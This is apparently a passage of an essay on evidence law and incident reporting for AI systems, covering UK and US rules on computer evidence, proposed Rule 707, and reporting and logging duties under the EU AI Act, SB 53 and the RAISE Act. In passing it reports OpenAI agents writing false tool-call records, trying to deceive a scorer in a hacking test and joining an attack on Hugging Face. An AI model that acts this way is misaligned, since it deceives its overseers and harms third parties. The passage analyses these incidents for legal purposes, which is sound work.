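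Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, was willing to try this but pointed out that it leaves the presumption in place. He cited a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements in other countries. In France, for example, the party relying on digital evidence must show that it is reliable and unaltered. Arbuthnot noted that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt. That is a fair answer to the objection about delay, but a letter's summary of foreign law doesn't show how strictly courts apply it.

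On 1 May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) approved draft rules on computer evidence, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers. It also worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked properly. In June, it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, the new rules could make computer records easier to challenge but could not abolish the presumption that the computer worked properly.

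Any reform also needs a definition of computer evidence. The Ministry of Justice wants to cover evidence that software generates, such as accounts and fraud alerts, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. An agent's transcript contains both, since software records the tool calls and the model writes the explanations. A monitoring alert resembles a fraud alert, so it would probably be covered. The tool-call record might or might not be covered, although it is often the most important evidence.

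### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

US federal courts treat authenticity and reliability as separate questions. A party can often use a certificate to establish that a record came from a particular computer, but the other side may still argue that the record is wrong. When an expert witness bases an opinion on an AI system, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that the method is reliable. But a party might avoid this test by offering the AI's output directly, or through an employee who ran the system without knowing how it works.

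Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. It would apply to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it in court. The party offering it would have to show that it:

- helps the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The judge would decide on the balance of probabilities whether the evidence is reliable. That standard would not apply to the final verdict, so a jury could still reject an AI's conclusion that the judge had admitted.

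The version of the rule that the judiciary published in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated" evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal group that supports free markets, objected that on a literal reading this includes a computer printout (WLF 2026). The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others thought the rule too narrow because it covers only evidence that a party admits came from AI. Some also complained that poorer litigants could not afford the experts.

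Another criticism was that the rule would encourage people to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. This seems right, because a party can already try to offer such evidence without the rule, and it is not clear that Rule 702 applies.

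The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the proposal in May after two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and would require advance notice to the other side. An expert would normally have to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. The draft's note suggests that judges ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

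The committee then decided not to advance even this version until it had heard from technical experts. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that panelists at the committee's 15 October meeting in Boston struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from "ordinary uses of software". On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years.

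If the rule ever takes effect, it probably won't apply to most of an agent's transcript, because a tool-call entry is a record of an event, not an expert opinion. The rule would matter more for an AI system that reads transcripts and draws conclusions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. A party presenting that estimate without an expert would need to show how often the model misclassifies transcripts, and the investigators did not publish that error rate.

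The committee is also drafting a rule for deepfakes. Under the draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party relying on the item must then prove that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text as well as video, so it could apply to the false tool-call records that OpenAI's agents wrote. A judge might reasonably want evidence that the transcript in question contained such records, not only that other transcripts did.

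### When a company must report an incident

Regulators usually want possible incidents reported long before anyone could prove them in court. Three laws set quite different triggers for these reports.

| Law | What starts the duty | Deadline | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", between a high-risk system and a serious incident | Immediately, and within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on the postponed high-risk rules, which start on 2 December 2027 |
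| California's SB 53 | "Discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, in the text legislators passed in 2025 | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 has the clearest rule about uncertain causes. If somebody dies, the duty to report begins as soon as the provider suspects that its system was responsible. Serious incidents also include those that the system led to only indirectly. For example, if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the hospital may not know whether the doctor would have made the same choice anyway. The provider could still have to report the incident if it is reasonably likely that its system contributed.

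SB 53 has no comparable wording about likelihood, so a company could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until it is fairly sure. That argument is weaker under New York's text. However, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office described the 72 hours as starting when a company determines that an incident occurred. That would be a higher threshold, but a company that waited for certainty would still be taking a legal risk.

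The standard of proof is low, but most categories of incident that companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer during a hacking test. Whether this falls into that category depends less on the logs than on what the test was designed to elicit and how dangerous the behaviour was.

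The trigger for a reporting deadline can also be hard to date. If a 72-hour rule had applied to OpenAI, and the Hugging Face intrusion had been serious enough to fall under it, the deadline could have been 23 July, because the match between the two companies' records on 20 July clearly gave OpenAI a reasonable belief that its agents were involved. But OpenAI had found on 5 July that someone or something had taken control of its Artifactory server. That was good evidence of a security failure at OpenAI, though not of an attack on anyone else, so the deadline would depend on which of the two counted as the incident.

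### Why a report needs less proof than a verdict

The two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the system caused the incident, $c$ the cost of an unnecessary report, and $b$ the cost of failing to report a real incident. Reporting is better on average when

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If failing to report a real incident is 20 times as bad as filing an unnecessary report, a company should report whenever the probability of a real incident is above 1/21, or about 5%. In an ordinary civil case, wrongly finding a company liable is roughly as bad as wrongly clearing it, so $b$ and $c$ are equal and the threshold is 50%. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, that implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, for a criminal conviction, although courts don't use such a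 number.

These laws also keep the consequences of a mistaken report fairly mild. Article 73 allows a company to send an incomplete report first and complete it later. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. A report starts an investigation in which the regulator can ask for logs, and is not itself a finding. Some incidents will turn out to have nothing to do with the system, as with the Tesla crashes reported to NHTSA.

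A lower reporting threshold can have drawbacks. If companies reported every alert, regulators would have the same problem as AISI's scanner, with a few real incidents among many harmless alerts. Companies might also search less carefully if they had to report any incident they found. Requiring them to keep logs helps with the second problem, because a regulator can later check what a company could have known.

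### What the EU requires companies to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

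Only one group of systems has a list of specific things to record. A system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, must log:

- when each use started and ended;
- the database it searched;
- the input that produced a match;
- the people who checked the result.

These records would be good evidence that the system ran and of who reviewed its answer. They would not show the effect of a false match, so an investigator would need police records to find out whether officers arrested the wrong person.

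The requirement is much vaguer for other high-risk systems. Suppose an employer uses an agent to reject job applicants. A detailed log could contain the instructions, the applicant's file, the tool call that sent the rejection and the mail server's reply. That would be strong evidence of the call and its execution, and some evidence of who directed it. But a provider might argue that it needs to log only errors and changes to the system, and such a log could omit an ordinary rejection. Article 12 also doesn't require tamper-evident logs, such as the hash chains that HANSARD would use.

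A technical standard could settle some of these details. The international standards bodies circulated a draft on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. Their European counterparts aimed to finish the main standards for the Act by the end of 2026. A provider that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act only after the European Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

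The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were delayed. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the logging rules would not cover most of the agents in the 2025 and 2026 cases. A general coding assistant is not usually a high-risk system, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* first asked for the crash data about four years after the crash, and many subpostmasters waited more than a decade for evidence of Horizon's faults.

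The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies another reason to keep records. It covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and it fails to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. So if an injured person sues over an AI system, a missing log could count against the company that should have produced it. The directive would have helped a defendant like Misra very little, because it concerns compensation, not criminal charges.
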